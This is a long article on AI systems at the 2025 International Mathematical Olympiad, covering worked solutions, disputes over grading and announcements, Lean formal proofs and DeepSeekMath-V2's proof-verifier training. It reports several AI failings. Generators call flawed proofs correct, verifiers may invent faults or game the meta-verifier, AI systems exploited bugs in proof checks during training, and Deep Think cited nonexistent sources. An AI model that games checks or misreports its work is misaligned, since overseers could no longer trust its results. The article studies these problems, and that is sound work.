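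The rule holds for every pair of numbers, so a natural first step is to set *a* and *b* both equal to *n*. Then *f*(*n*) divides *n*^*n* − *f*(*n*)^*f*(*n*). Since *f*(*n*) also divides the second term, it must divide *n*^*n*. So for a prime *p*, *f*(*p*) is either 1 or a power of *p*.

Now suppose that *f*(*p*) is greater than 1 for some prime *p*, and put *a* = *p*. Then *p* divides *b*^*p* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*p*). By Fermat's little theorem, raising a number to the power *p* does not change its remainder on division by *p*. Since *f*(*p*) is a power of *p*, both exponents drop out, which leaves

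$$p\ \text{divides}\ b-f(b)\quad\text{for every } b$$

If this happens for infinitely many primes, then *b* − *f*(*b*) has infinitely many prime divisors, so it must be zero and *f*(*b*) = *b* for every *b*.

Otherwise, only finitely many primes have *f*(*p*) > 1. Any prime *q* outside that set has *f*(*q*) = 1, so every prime in the set divides *q* − 1. The set can't be {2, 3}, for example, because 5 is outside it and 3 does not divide 4. In general, let *M* be the product of the primes in the set. If *M* is greater than 2, let *q* be a prime factor of *M* − 1. It can't be in the set, so *q* − 1 would have to be a multiple of *M*, which is impossible because *q* is smaller than *M*. The set is therefore either empty or {2}, and *f*(*p*) = 1 for every odd prime.

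Prime inputs also restrict the other values of *f*. For any odd prime *p*, putting *a* = *n* and *b* = *p* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *p*^*n* − 1. Since *p* does not divide *p*^*n* − 1, it cannot divide *f*(*n*), so *f*(*n*) is always a power of 2. Because *f*(*n*) also divides *n*^*n*, it equals 1 when *n* is odd.

To see how large that power can be, put *b* = 5. Since *f*(5) = 1, *f*(*n*) divides 5^*n* − 1. If 2^*k* is the highest power of 2 that divides *n*, the highest power that divides 5^*n* − 1 is 2^(*k*+2). For *n* = 4, these are 4 and 16, because 5⁴ − 1 = 624 = 16 × 39. Therefore

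$$f(n)\le 2^{k+2}=4\cdot 2^k\le 4n$$

One example shows that 4 can't be lowered. Let *f*(*n*) be 1 for odd *n*, 16 for *n* = 4, and 2 for every other even *n*. Only the case *a* = 4 takes any work, because 16 must divide *b*⁴ − *f*(*b*)¹⁶. If *b* is odd, this is *b*⁴ − 1, which is a multiple of 16. If *b* is even, both terms are multiples of 16. Since *f*(4) = 16 = 4 × 4, the answer is *c* = 4.

The argument with *M* comes from the five proofs in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025). At that step, Chen chooses a large prime with a suitable remainder and cites Dirichlet's theorem to show that one exists, so Deep Think's version needs less background. The two proofs are otherwise close, though Deep Think gets the bound from *b* = 3 instead of 5, and both end with the same example.

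According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's proof also takes this route. The logic is complete, though the proof is written in the model's usual informal style. After showing that an odd prime can't divide *f*(*n*), the model wrote "impossible. So cannot." and went on to the next step.

A proof that is short for a human reader can still be long in a formal language. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover Announcement* reports that the Chinese company's theorem prover needed three days and 2,000 lines of code for the same problem.

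### Problem 1

P1 had the lowest rating, yet public models did badly on it. The points (*a*, *b*) with positive whole-number coordinates and *a* + *b* ≤ *n* + 1 form a triangle with *n* points along each side. Exactly *n* lines must cover all of these points. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

When *n* = 4, nine points lie on the outline of the triangle. A line that does not run along a side meets the outline at most twice, so four such lines cover at most eight of the nine points, and at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle covered by three lines. The removed line was not sunny, so the number of sunny lines stays the same.

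The same count works for every larger *n*, so the problem reduces to *n* = 3, a step Chen's notes describe in one sentence. In that case, three lines cover six points. If one of them runs along a side, the other two cover the remaining three points, and at most one of those two is sunny. If none does, each line covers exactly two points and all three lines are sunny. The possible numbers of sunny lines are therefore 0, 1 and 3.

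Deep Think removed all the non-sunny lines in one step. Suppose that *v* of the *n* lines are vertical. In a column without its own vertical line, each point must lie on a different line, and only *n* − *v* lines are available. Each of the first *v* columns has more than *n* − *v* points, so the vertical lines must be exactly those columns. The same reasoning applies to the other two directions. The *k* sunny lines must then cover the remaining triangle, which has *k* points on each side, and counting the points on its outline shows that *k* is at most 3. It can't be 2, because any line through two points of the three-point triangle is parallel to a side.

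Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, took this as a sign that language models lack spatial intuition. A person can see that a smaller triangle is left over, while the model has to prove it with inequalities and a change of coordinates. He found OpenAI's proof logically similar and guessed that both models had just needed more thinking time to find a way to avoid the geometry.

In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader found OpenAI's proof very human, because he had taken the same approach, and Google's less intuitive but much neater. Another doubted that Google's was neater overall but called its lemma about the columns "a very nice one" and pointed out that it handles the awkward case *k* = 2 with almost no extra work. Their praise for Google's proof is justified, because Deep Think's algebra proves more than the one-sentence reduction does. Burnham's explanation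 fits the public models' poor scores on P1 better than it fits this proof.

### Problems 2, 4 and 5

Burnham thought P4 and P5 could be solved by taking the obvious approach. In P4, each term of a sequence is the sum of the three largest divisors of the previous term, excluding that term itself. If a term is 72, the next is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. The one after is 39 + 26 + 13, which is also 78, so the sequence stays at 78. Deep Think and Chen both show, mostly by checking cases, that every term must be a multiple of 6 and that each step then either multiplies the term by 13/12 or leaves it unchanged.

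In P5, Alice and Bazza take turns choosing nonnegative numbers. If turn *n* is Alice's, she must keep the sum of all the numbers so far to at most *λn*. If it is Bazza's, he must keep the sum of their squares to at most *n*. Whoever can't move loses. If Bazza always plays the largest number he can, the squares in each pair of turns add up to 2, so the two numbers add up to at least √2. Alice's limit rises by only 2*λ* per pair, so she eventually can't move if *λ* is below 1/√2. Above that value, she can play 0 until the sum is far enough below her limit, then choose one number so large that Bazza can't move. Deep Think found the same strategies that Chen gives.

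P2 involves two intersecting circles and requires a proof that a certain line is tangent to a third circle. Deep Think introduced a new point that forms a parallelogram with one of the intersection points and the two centers, then proved that the line is tangent to the third circle at that point. Chen's proof uses the same point but chases angles, while Deep Think calculated distances with vectors. Chen recalls the coordinators joking that "it was impossible to write a false conjecture" about the problem, which can be solved in many ways.

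### Problem 6

In P6, the solver must find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles can be any size but can't overlap, and the solver chooses where the uncovered squares go.

The obvious arrangement puts the gaps on the diagonal. The first and last rows then need one strip each and the other 2,023 rows need two, for a total of 4,048. With the gaps on the diagonal, no tiling uses fewer tiles, because 4,048 squares lie immediately beside the gaps and any tile that covered two of them would also cover a gap.

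Moving the gaps does better, as a 4 × 4 grid shows. Dots mark the gaps, and each letter is one tile:

```
Diagonal gaps: 6 tiles     Better gaps: 5 tiles

      . A A A                   A . B B
      B . C C                   A C C .
      D D . E                   . C C D
      F F F .                   E E . D
```

Tile C in the second grid touches a gap on each of its four sides. *IMO 2025 Q6*, a page of notes by someone who attempted the problem, points out that no tile can touch more than four gaps, since the row or column next to each side contains only one. Each side of a gap must touch a tile unless it lies on the edge of the grid. Diagonal tiles touch two of these sides on average, so tiles like C are twice as efficient.

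The next step is easy to get wrong. *IMO 2025 Q6* built larger grids out of copies of the 4 × 4 pattern, which takes 25 tiles for a 16 × 16 grid when 21 are enough. The central squares should grow with the grid. A 9 × 9 grid needs only 12 tiles, four of them 3 × 3 squares and the other eight around the edge. For a grid of side *m*², *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) counts (*m* − 1)² central squares and 4(*m* − 1) edge tiles. Since 2025 = 45², this gives

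$$44^2+4\cdot 44=1936+176=2112$$

This pattern is hard to see in small cases. In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 compute the exact minimum for grids of side 2 to 8, which gave 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11. A linear formula, (3*n* − 1)/2 rounded down, fits all seven. It first fails at side 9, where it gives 13 instead of 12, and for 2025 it gives 3,037. GPT-5 first guessed 4,048, then this formula. It found the correct formula only after a person suggested looking at perfect squares. Wu and colleagues call such prompts generic, but this one removed much of the difficulty.

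A solver who has found 2,112 still has to prove that no arrangement of gaps allows fewer tiles. For one arrangement, this can be easy. In the 4 × 4 grid with five tiles, no tile can cover two of the corner squares, or a corner and the square in row 2, column 2, without covering a gap, so those five squares need five different tiles. But the proof has to hold for every arrangement, and the squares that work for one may not work for another.

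The key is a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres about lists of numbers. Here the list gives the column of the gap in each row, from top to bottom. If the longest increasing sequence that can be picked out of this list in order has length *a*, and the longest decreasing one has length *b*, the theorem implies that *ab* is at least 2025, so *a* + *b* is at least 90.

*notes on imo 2025* (2026) sketches how this limits the tiles. The idea is to mark some sides of the gaps so that no tile touches two marked sides. A gap in neither sequence gets one mark, a gap in one sequence gets two, and the gap where the sequences cross gets four. That makes 2025 + *a* + *b* + 1 marks. At most four are on the edge of the grid, where no tile is needed, so the number of tiles is at least

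$$2025+a+b-3\ge 2025+90-3=2112$$

The sketch itself has a gap, because the two sequences might not share an element, and a full proof has to cover that case too. In the list 3, 4, 8, 7, 2, 1, 5, 6, for example, the longest increasing sequence is 3, 4, 5, 6 and the longest decreasing one is 8, 7, 2, 1. In February 2026, lean-tom (2026) posted a complete proof of about 4,700 lines to the Lean community's chat.

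Finding the answer to the problem and proving it optimal call for different skills. *notes on imo 2025*, written by someone who had never competed in an olympiad, describes finding the construction with 2,112 tiles but needing a forum post to prove it optimal. Burnham inferred that language models in July 2025 had not even found the right answer, because MathArena's grading scheme gave a point for the construction and no model earned it.

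*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) prints a solution that takes a false shortcut to 4,048. The solution relies on the claim that reordering the columns can always move the gaps onto the diagonal without changing the number of tiles. Reordering does move the gaps there, but it also cuts tiles apart. In the 4 × 4 grid above, it would send the two columns of tile C to opposite sides.

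### How much five solved problems could show

Burnham argued that the contest revealed little about new abilities because it had no problems rated between 25 and 50. By Google's account, Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 and AlphaProof one rated 40, so solving five rated 25 or below was nothing new. Failing the one rated 50 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The models' limit could have been anywhere in between. Chen independently reached much the same view. He was impressed by the progress since 2024, but saw an "unusually large chasm" between P6 and the rest and wanted to see how models would do on problems of intermediate difficulty.

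The proof of P3 supports Burnham's case. Each step is a standard substitution, and the models made these substitutions in nearly the same order as people do. His case is weaker where it relies on human difficulty ratings. P1 and P2 were much harder than P3 for public models, although Chen rated both easier, so solving them was a bigger change than the ratings suggest. Huang and Yang later got proofs of both from the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro by sampling more, which suggests that the model was already able to solve them but seldom produced a finished proof.

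Reliability is therefore the more convincing achievement, and Burnham gave the systems credit for it. Each had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. If the results are independent, a system needs about an 87% chance of solving each of five problems to have a 50% chance of solving them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned only 38% of the points on these five problems, even when it could choose among 32 drafts.

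Chen says the marking on P3 was strict and lists errors that students made, such as proving *f*(*p*) = 1 only for large primes, or miscounting powers of 2 and getting too small a value of *c*. Some gave an example with *f*(2) = 8, which satisfies the bound *f*(*n*) ≤ 4*n* but is impossible because the first step of the proof shows that *f*(2) must divide 2² = 4. Deep Think's proof contains none of these errors.

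It is harder to judge how far such reliability extends. Burnham thought it mattered well beyond mathematics, because no program can check a written proof, yet experts agree closely on which proofs are valid. A contributor to the forum discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* objected that proofs are not a good example of work that is hard to verify. Expert agreement does make proofs easier to judge than most writing or planning. Research mathematics is also less forgiving than an olympiad. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician says that every model she had asked made the same subtle mistake about a recent topic in her field, and that she would never trust a model's proof she could not check herself.

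Some evidence about problems in the chasm came from the 2024 exam. Burnham's favorite IMO problem is that year's P5, in which a snail must cross a grid of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible. The version of Deep Think that Google released to subscribers got it wrong all six times Burnham tried. More encouragingly, the gold-medal version scored 32 points on altered versions of the six 2024 problems. The three easier problems were worth only 21, so at least 11 points came from the three whose originals had ratings of 35 or higher. Solutions to the originals had been public for a year, so this is weaker evidence than the same score on a new exam.

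## Disputes over grading, timing and disclosure

Outsiders who read the proofs published in July 2025 generally found the five solutions sound. Later disputes were mostly about the claim to gold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their proofs marked in different ways, and no outsider had watched either model work. OpenAI had also announced its score on the evening the students received their medals.

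### When the companies announced their scores

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 15 and 16 | Contestants sit the exam |
| July 16 | AI companies working with the IMO reportedly agree on a date for announcements |
| July 19 | Closing ceremony; OpenAI announces its score at about 6 p.m. local time |
| July 20 | Harmonic, another AI company, says the IMO Board asked participating companies to wait until July 28 |
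| July 21 | Google DeepMind announces its score |

Harmonic's post gives the clearest account of the request. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) quotes the post as saying the request covered the "leading AI companies that participated". Mikhail Samin, who took up the organizers' complaints on X, said these companies agreed to the date in person on July 16. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025), which collects many of the statements from that week, instead says they agreed to wait until "the following Monday", when Google announced. July 21 and July 28 were both Mondays, which may explain the confusion.

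OpenAI had not joined this arrangement. Noam Brown said that the IMO had emailed the company about two months earlier regarding a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and he said that nobody had offered it a natural-language option. Shortly before the announcement, he spoke to an organizer, who asked him to wait until after the closing ceremony. According to Willison, Brown also said that nobody had requested a later date. In an earlier post, Brown had written that OpenAI wasn't in touch with the IMO, which seems inconsistent with the email unless he meant contact about this particular test.

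Samin disagreed, writing that the organizers had directly asked OpenAI not to announce its result immediately after the contest. His account was secondhand, while Brown was describing his own conversation. However, Brown had more reason to defend the company.

Samin's claim that OpenAI announced its result before the closing ceremony is probably wrong. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer who helped set and grade the problems, says the announcement came within an hour after the students received their medals. Joseph Myers, a coordinator who also marked AlphaProof's solutions in 2024, complained that it came before the closing party. Myers's post and Samin's both call the timing "rude and inappropriate", so someone may have confused the party with the ceremony when repeating the complaint.

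Myers made his complaint in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a thread in the Lean community's chat. He had spoken to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, who was happy for him to report the general feeling among the Jury and coordinators. The coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony before announcing results. Myers said he was not speaking for the IMO or its Board.

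The evidence suggests that the embargo was an agreement among companies that had chosen to work with the IMO, so Edwards went too far in writing that OpenAI appeared to have violated it. According to Brown, OpenAI did what the one organizer he consulted had asked. OpenAI could still have learned of the later date by contacting the IMO in advance, as a person involved in the process told Samin.

Google DeepMind also announced before July 28, and Edwards reported that OpenAI's post had prompted the company to do so earlier than planned. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company had waited at the Board's request and had since received permission to publish. A rumor that Google was only waiting for its marketing department turned out to be false, and Willison corrected his mention of it.

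The rush to announce results also affected grading. *IMO 2025* describes employees of another, unnamed AI company bringing laptops to the celebratory dinner and asking graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. In late June, Myers had warned that companies in a hurry might announce results while the people best placed to comment were still busy at the IMO or traveling home.

### Two ways of reaching 35 points

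Three former IMO medalists independently graded each of OpenAI's proofs, then agreed unanimously on a score. Edwards reported that the grading was blind and that OpenAI planned to publish its rubrics with the proofs. However, blind grading could do little to hide the model's identity because its clipped style was so unusual.

The IMO's own grading process, called coordination, has more stages, which Evan Chen describes on his blog, vEnhance. Coordinators try a problem themselves, then write a grading scheme before they see any student's work. They and the national team leaders read the solutions separately, then meet to agree on a mark. The leaders argue for their students, and the coordinators try to treat every country alike. A problem captain helps with difficult cases.

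The schemes are confidential, and their details would be hard for an outsider to guess. The coordinators took nearly a day to write a first draft for the snail problem at the 2024 IMO. Only two of its 11 items mattered for almost all the solutions, and Chen spent several meetings explaining those two to team leaders. In 2025, his team argued at length about how to mark a deduction on P3 that he thinks no student used, and he wished the scheme had covered some mistakes that students did make.

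A small difference between grading schemes can change a medal. Petrov and colleagues' scheme for P1 of the 2025 USAMO, for example, deducted one point for assuming the number of digits without proof, which another scheme might have allowed. At the 2025 IMO, gold required 35 points, and OpenAI's model, which submitted nothing for P6, scored exactly 35. A one-point deduction would have left it with a silver medal.

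Suppose a strict marker has a 5% chance of finding a one-point fault in each of five apparently complete proofs. If the chances are independent, the total stays at 35 with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

At 2% per proof, this rises to about 0.90. Small doubts about each proof therefore add up to a noticeable doubt about the medal.

TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that Thang Luong, who led Google's IMO project, objected that OpenAI's graders had not used the official guidelines. It attributes the same objection to Samin, whom it wrongly calls OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Luong had an interest in the comparison, but he was right that graders without the official guidelines could only estimate the official mark.

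The estimate was probably accurate. Grading schemes matter most for incomplete work, and a complete, correct proof earns 7 points under any reasonable scheme. In the comments on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a reader who examined both companies' answers to P1, P4 and P5 expected full marks on all of them. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, most of the students who scored 35 points also had five perfect scores and a zero.

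The writing style of OpenAI's proofs was the main reason for doubt. One participant in Jiang's thread could not follow them and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), another thread in the Lean chat, Alex Meiburg reported that some people would take points off a student who wrote like this. He still preferred this style to the polished phrases that hid invalid steps in earlier models' proofs.

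Google's official grading had critics too. Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had graded and certified the results by the criteria used for students. A day later, *IMO 2025* called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from sending work through the full process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* similarly noted that a quick check leaves out discussion with team leaders, other coordinators and problem captains.

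Neither post names Google or shows that its proofs received only a quick check. Google, unlike OpenAI, had confirmation from the IMO's president. But Google did not say in its announcement how many coordinators had read the proofs or whether they followed every stage of coordination. The extra stages would probably have made little difference to five complete solutions, but they would have mattered if any proof had a gap.

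### What the IMO's president confirmed

In the IMO's closing-day statement of July 19, its president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organization "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including how much computation the models used, whether humans were involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or a model produces it.

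Two days later, Google's announcement quoted him as confirming that the company had earned 35 points, "a gold medal score". He said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reported both the confirmation and the earlier caution.

The IMO apparently wrote the first statement before OpenAI's announcement that evening, though it is easy to mistake for a response to OpenAI. The statement mentions an event "later this morning". The passage just before Dolinar's words is about companies that the IMO had invited to a side event and that had privately tested their models on the problems. His caution therefore applied to the companies working with the IMO as much as to anyone else.

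The two statements are compatible because coordinators can give a proof 7 points without knowing how a company produced it. Luong and Lockhart made the same distinction in a note at the end of their announcement, where they wrote that the IMO's review did not cover Google's system, processes or underlying model.

The second statement does go further in one respect, because a gold-medal score normally implies exam conditions, which Dolinar had said the IMO could not confirm. Google made this easy to overlook by writing in its headline that Deep Think had "officially" reached the gold-medal standard. The IMO had confirmed the marks, but only Google had vouched for the time limit and the absence of human help.

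A coordinator who receives one solution to P3 also cannot tell whether the model wrote it on the first attempt or staff picked it from a hundred. The IMO had no public procedure for reporting failures. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* pointed out that a student's zero on a problem is still published, while a company could keep a poor result to itself.

### Kevin Buzzard's objections and the replies

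Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had raised most of these problems in Jiang's thread on June 28. He thought that coordinators, not a company's own team, should mark the proofs, and that the AI should submit one solution instead of writing 100 for the team to choose from. He disliked the secrecy because science is supposed to be reproducible. Since nobody knew which companies were taking part or which would stay silent after a bad result, he expected "possible chaos" in July.

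Buzzard was, in effect, objecting that companies could choose the conditions of their own test and then grade it themselves. After OpenAI's announcement, he called the early publicity distasteful.

Myers had suggested a fairer procedure in the same thread. Coordinators who had marked students' solutions to a problem would also mark the AI's. The AI could make many attempts, but it would have to select which ones to submit itself, within a length limit.

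That would partly answer the mathematician Emily Riehl, who argued in Scientific American that choosing the best of several attempts makes the comparison with students unfair. She likened it to several students working separately and then submitting only their best solution. Myers's rule would allow an AI system to select from several attempts if no person did the choosing. His rule is better for measuring what an AI system can do unaided, while Riehl's objection matters more when comparing the system with a single student.

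In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Terence Tao imagined an IMO team whose leader could change the rules. He listed seven changes that could turn a team unsure of bronze into one that reliably wins gold, and said he was not referring to any single result. The table compares his changes with what OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported.

| Tao's change to the exam | What the two companies reported |
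|---|---|
| Students get days per problem, or a machine that speeds up their time | Both kept to the time limit but did not disclose the total computation |
| The leader rewrites the problems | Both models read the official statements |
| Students use computers, textbooks or the internet | Neither model used tools or the internet; Google's had a collection of solutions |
| Students work together and share partial progress | Both used parallel computation, and Google's model could combine solutions |
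| The leader suggests approaches or steps in | OpenAI reported no IMO-specific context; Google gave general hints |
| The leader submits only the best solution | No outsider checked how either company's final proofs were chosen |
| A team that does badly withdraws in silence | Either company could have kept a bad result private |

Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed in advance. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* replied that most of Tao's concerns did not apply unless OpenAI was lying. The table supports that reply on rewritten problems, tools and hints. The reply is weaker on shared work and selection, because OpenAI said little about how it combined its parallel attempts.

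The published proofs are the best answer to the charge that OpenAI graded its own work. The company put them online within about two hours of its announcement, and a link to them soon appeared in *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025). Anyone who doubted the panel could check the proofs for mistakes, and Epoch AI, for example, went through them problem by problem. OpenAI also did not write the problems, so it had much less control over this test than a company usually has over its own benchmark.

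Mowshowitz replied more broadly that the critics were faulting the details of a remarkable feat. He considered Tao's objections valid but thought they mattered mainly for comparing one model with another. He argued that almost all high school students would still score zero even with most of the advantages Tao described. He also thought it fair for a model to run many processes at once, since it could do the same in ordinary use.

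That is a strong argument that the models had real mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that they were reliable. As with Huang and Yang's reruns, a system that wins gold one time in five has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five runs. The same calculation applies if five companies each have a one-in-five chance and only the winners announce. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Google ran the exam repeatedly and hid the failures, but published proofs can't rule it out, because a proof the model rarely finds is just as correct as one it could produce every time. A company could settle the matter by registering its method and number of attempts before the exam, then publishing the result whatever it was.

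### Proofs that a computer can check

ByteDance and Harmonic avoided much of the dispute over grading by submitting formal proofs. ByteDance, which the IMO had officially invited to take part, used its Seed-Prover system. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), a separate geometry program solved P2 instantly. Seed-Prover proved P5 at its medium compute setting and needed its highest setting for three other problems.

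Harmonic's system, Aristotle, also reached a gold-medal score with formal solutions. The main difference, according to *Aristotle* (2025), is that Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and revises it until Lean accepts it, while Aristotle builds its proof one step at a time. A model that reasons in ordinary language guides Aristotle's search through possible steps. Aristotle also breaks problems into smaller results, called lemmas, and uses those it has proved to help with the rest.

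If Lean accepts a proof, every step is valid, however strange the proof looks. Graders don't have to give unclear steps the benefit of the doubt, and anyone with the files can repeat the check. Myers thought this made marking easier as long as the only possible scores were 0 and 7, since Lean gives no partial credit.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. P3, where *f*(*a*) must divide *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for every *a* and *b*, can easily be mistranslated. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. If a translator wrote the condition with natural numbers instead of integers, the function *f*(*n*) = *n*² would satisfy it. The second term would be *b* to the power 2*a*², which is never smaller than *b*^*a*, so the subtraction would always give 0, which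 every positive number divides. But *n*² grows faster than any constant times *n*, so the constant the problem asks for would not exist, and the correct answer, *c* = 4, would be false in the formal version.

Some accurate Lean translations of a problem may be easier for a machine to work with than others. Buzzard worried that a company could try several and keep the one on which its system made progress. He had emailed the organizers to suggest an official Lean version of the problems, but they did not reply. Myers also wanted a single standard version, though he noted that Lean's library still lacked some of the definitions needed for geometry.

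Problems that ask for an answer raise a further difficulty. P6 asks for the smallest number of tiles, and a formal version needs something in the blank:

$$\text{smallest number of tiles}=\ \_\_\_$$

If a person puts the answer to P6, 2,112, into the formal statement, the system no longer has to find it, which no public model managed in July 2025. If the system may fill in anything, it could write "the smallest number of tiles" in formal language, and Lean would accept the resulting statement because it is true by definition. A person therefore has to decide what counts as an answer and check that the system found it. This also applies to four of the five problems that OpenAI and Google solved, since only P2 asked for a proof alone.

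Myers warned that it is surprisingly complicated to confirm that a Lean file contains a valid proof of the intended statement. AI systems had found bugs in such checks during training. A careful reviewer has to check that Lean reports no error and that the file doesn't add an assumption or change a definition.

A Lean check doesn't show how long a system worked or how much help it had. Riehl noted that both companies' systems needed specially written versions of the questions and took days to solve them. By her count, ByteDance solved four problems, enough for silver. *Seed-Prover* describes proofs of five, and *Aristotle* calls the same performance gold. Both counts could be right if ByteDance's system finished its fifth proof after the contest entry closed. A late proof would still pass a Lean check, so someone has to set the time limit.

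Formal proofs make it easier to test a system on many problems because nobody has to mark them by hand. *Seed-Prover* reports that the system proved 121 of 155 past IMO problems, or 78.1%. This is much better evidence than the 2025 result that the system did not depend on one lucky exam. However, solutions to the past problems may have been in its training data, so the figure is weaker evidence of how it performs on new ones.

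## Published methods, public models and perfect scores, August 2025 to late 2026

Many of the disputes over the July 2025 results arose because outsiders had no access to the systems. On August 1, Google gave them some access by releasing a faster version of Deep Think for $249.99 a month. VentureBeat's *Google releases Olympiad medal-winning Gemini 2.5 Deep Think AI publicly* reported that Google called this version "bronze". If that label refers to a medal on the 2025 problems, the faster version would have earned at least 19 points, compared with 35 for the gold-medal version.

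Epoch AI tested the public version by hand because Google did not yet offer an API for it. Deep Think several times cited sources that did not exist or did not contain the result it attributed to them. Petrov and colleagues had suspected that a lack of web access caused such inventions. That is at best part of the explanation, because Deep Think could search the web, though it may not have done so.

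### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to mark its own proofs

Unlike OpenAI and Google, Shao and colleagues explained in detail in November 2025 how they had rewarded proofs that no program can check. DeepSeekMath-V2 has a generator that writes proofs and a verifier that marks them, and much of the method consists of closing loopholes in the marking.

They trained the verifier first. From the contest collections of the Art of Problem Solving site, they gathered 17,503 problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then marked a random sample of these proofs on a three-level scale:

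- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier takes a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and predicts the mark. If it predicts *s*′ and the expert gave *s*, its reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. For example, if it predicts 1 for a proof the expert marked 0.5, its reward is 0.5.

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that correctly predicts 0 gets full reward even if every fault it lists is imaginary. Imaginary faults would later misdirect the generator's attempts to repair its proof. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the mark. Experts again supplied the examples. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct mark with invented reasons can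 receive no reward.

After this change, the average quality score of the verifier's criticisms on held-out examples rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the quality scores, so part of the rise may only show that the verifier had learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier scores highly.

The generator then trained on the verifier's marks, and Shao and colleagues ran into the habit that had troubled the judges of the 2025 USAMO. When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found errors. They responded by making honest self-assessment part of the reward. Each response contains a proof, a self-criticism and a mark that the generator gives itself. As long as the response follows the required layout,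 the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m$$

where *s* is now the verifier's mark for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own mark and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for the self-criticism. With a perfect self-criticism score (*m* = 1), the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
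| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A failed proof scores 0.24 if the generator labels it a failure and 0 if the generator claims it is sound. An acknowledged failure still scores far less than a success, so the generator has little incentive to give up on a problem it could solve. If every proof is either sound or worthless, the generator maximizes its expected score by calling a proof sound whenever it estimates the chance of that to be above 50%. A penalty of 1 for wrong proofs would produce the same threshold in the "No answer" example.

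All of this depends on the verifier catching errors. If it misses the fatal flaw in the last row of the table and scores the proof 1, the bluff gets the full reward. Such misses become more likely as the generator improves, because its remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so the verifier needs new examples of them.

Marking those examples by hand is slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

1. The verifier examines each new proof many times.
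2. Whenever it reports a fault, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the criticisms with the lowest mark survive the vote, the proof gets that mark.
4. If no criticism survives, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to a human expert or out of the training set.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking altogether, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment. It relies on the observation that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. But if the verifier cannot detect a certain kind of error, repeating the check doesn't help, and the procedure will label proofs with that error as perfect.

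### Results on the IMO and the Putnam

On hard problems, the generator often correctly marked its own proof as incomplete but could not fix it within its limit of 128,000 tokens. Shao and colleagues fed each attempt back to the generator so it could try again, up to eight attempts in all. They ran 32 such sequences for each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the pool of proposals for that year's exam. Proofs improved with more attempts, and the proofs that the generator rated highest were much better than average. The verifier graded the proofs, so the experiment shows that the generator had learned the verifier's standards, which may differ from a mathematician's.

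Human experts did mark the proofs from the largest experiment, which used the search with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each described earlier.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant that year scored 90. On the IMO, it solved P1 to P5 and failed on P6, as the OpenAI and Google systems did. All three contests were over well before the paper appeared, so the problems were not fresh.

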